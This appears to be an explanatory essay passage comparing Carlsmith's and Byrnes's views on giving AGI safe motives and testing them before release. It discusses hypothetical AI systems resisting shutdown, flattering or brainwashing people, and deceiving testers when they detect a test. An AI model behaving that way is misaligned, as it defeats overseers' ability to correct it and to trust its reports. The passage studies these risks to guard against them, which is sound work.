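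Carlsmith accepts that a machine optimising the whole future for slightly wrong values would probably produce a world with little that people care about. He would rather build one that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting being switched off. Such a machine has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and he thinks sorting tolerates more error than maximising does. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably despite making some mistakes no person would. If it were used to produce the most catlike image possible, the same mistakes could matter much more.

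He gives the example of an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain cases. Such an AI might still refuse to tell any lie that would help it seize power. That would depend on where the two concepts differed, so a difference somewhere would not by itself make the AI dangerous.

The distinction affects how much a detector's errors matter. If an AGI maximises the summed happiness of everything its detector accepts, one cheap doll with a c of 0.6 can attract most of its spending. If it instead follows a rule against injuring anything with a c above 0.5, the doll is only a minor inconvenience. Engineers could even lower the threshold to 0.2 to protect people the detector only partly recognises, though the AGI would then also avoid injuring more dolls. Neither threshold would protect someone the detector misses entirely,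 such as a colleague in a respirator whose learned value had fallen to zero.

Carlsmith himself warns that a machine with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its rules failed to rule out. The rules might also carry too little weight to stop it, or so much that it became too cautious to be useful. Strange concepts make all of this harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in a machine more intelligent than people. He is also optimistic partly because today's AI systems learn concepts such as honesty early, from vast amounts of human writing. A brain-like AGI that learned mainly from experience might not get them so early.

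Byrnes also wants motives that work partly as limits on conduct, but he doubts that obedience is the right one. In his view, an AGI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. He would combine sympathy with pride in being honest. He imagines a pessimist objecting that sympathy would eventually override the pride, and that an AGI that wanted to fill the universe with hedonium could respect society's norms while gradually changing them until they allowed it. His imagined optimist answers that an AGI with pride in its conduct would notice what it was doing and object.

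The optimist adds that overwhelming sympathy would make the AGI ruthlessly maximise bliss and vanishingly weak sympathy does nothing, so some strength in between should be safe and useful. Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength. The argument also assumes that the sympathy is directed at the right objects. If the detector responds more strongly to dolls than to people, no strength of sympathy will make the AGI put people first.

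### Tests before release

Byrnes says a finished plan would need a test for each of its assumptions, and he has not yet written those tests. Some obvious tests follow from the ways detectors fail.

Testers would have to search for designs that fool a detector, using the kind of optimisation that Liang and colleagues used to make their patches. Testing on random objects would not be enough. If the detector made no mistakes on 300,000 of them, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate was below about one in 100,000. A powerful AGI searching through possible designs could still find thousands that fooled the detector.

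A test of the whole AGI should separate the cue from the feeling. For example, the AGI might have time to help either a woman with a paralysed face who types that she is in pain or a mechanical head that grimaces and feels nothing, but not both. An AGI that helped the head would probably be attached to the expression. The testers could then vary how hard it is to help each one, since an AGI that usually chose the woman might still abandon her when the head was much easier to help.

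They should also check that their tests catch faults. One team could build 20 versions of the AGI with known faults, such as a reversed sign or a detector that accepts dolls, and another team could try to find the faults without being told what they were. If the second team missed the faults in four versions, its approval of the release version would deserve little trust. Byrnes imagines that training a brain-like AGI would need little computing power, which would make these trials affordable. But he also expects rival groups to be only months behind, which would leave little time to run the trials.

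Carlsmith expects this kind of deliberate probing to be fairly good at revealing strange motives. He compares it to studying our distant ancestors, which could have shown quite clearly that they did not value reproduction for its own sake. For the probing to work, he says, engineers must keep some of the tests out of training, because an AI that has trained on a test may have learned only how to pass it. The AI must also not be trying to deceive them. Byrnes expects that a ruthless AGI would try to deceive them if it could tell when it was being tested.
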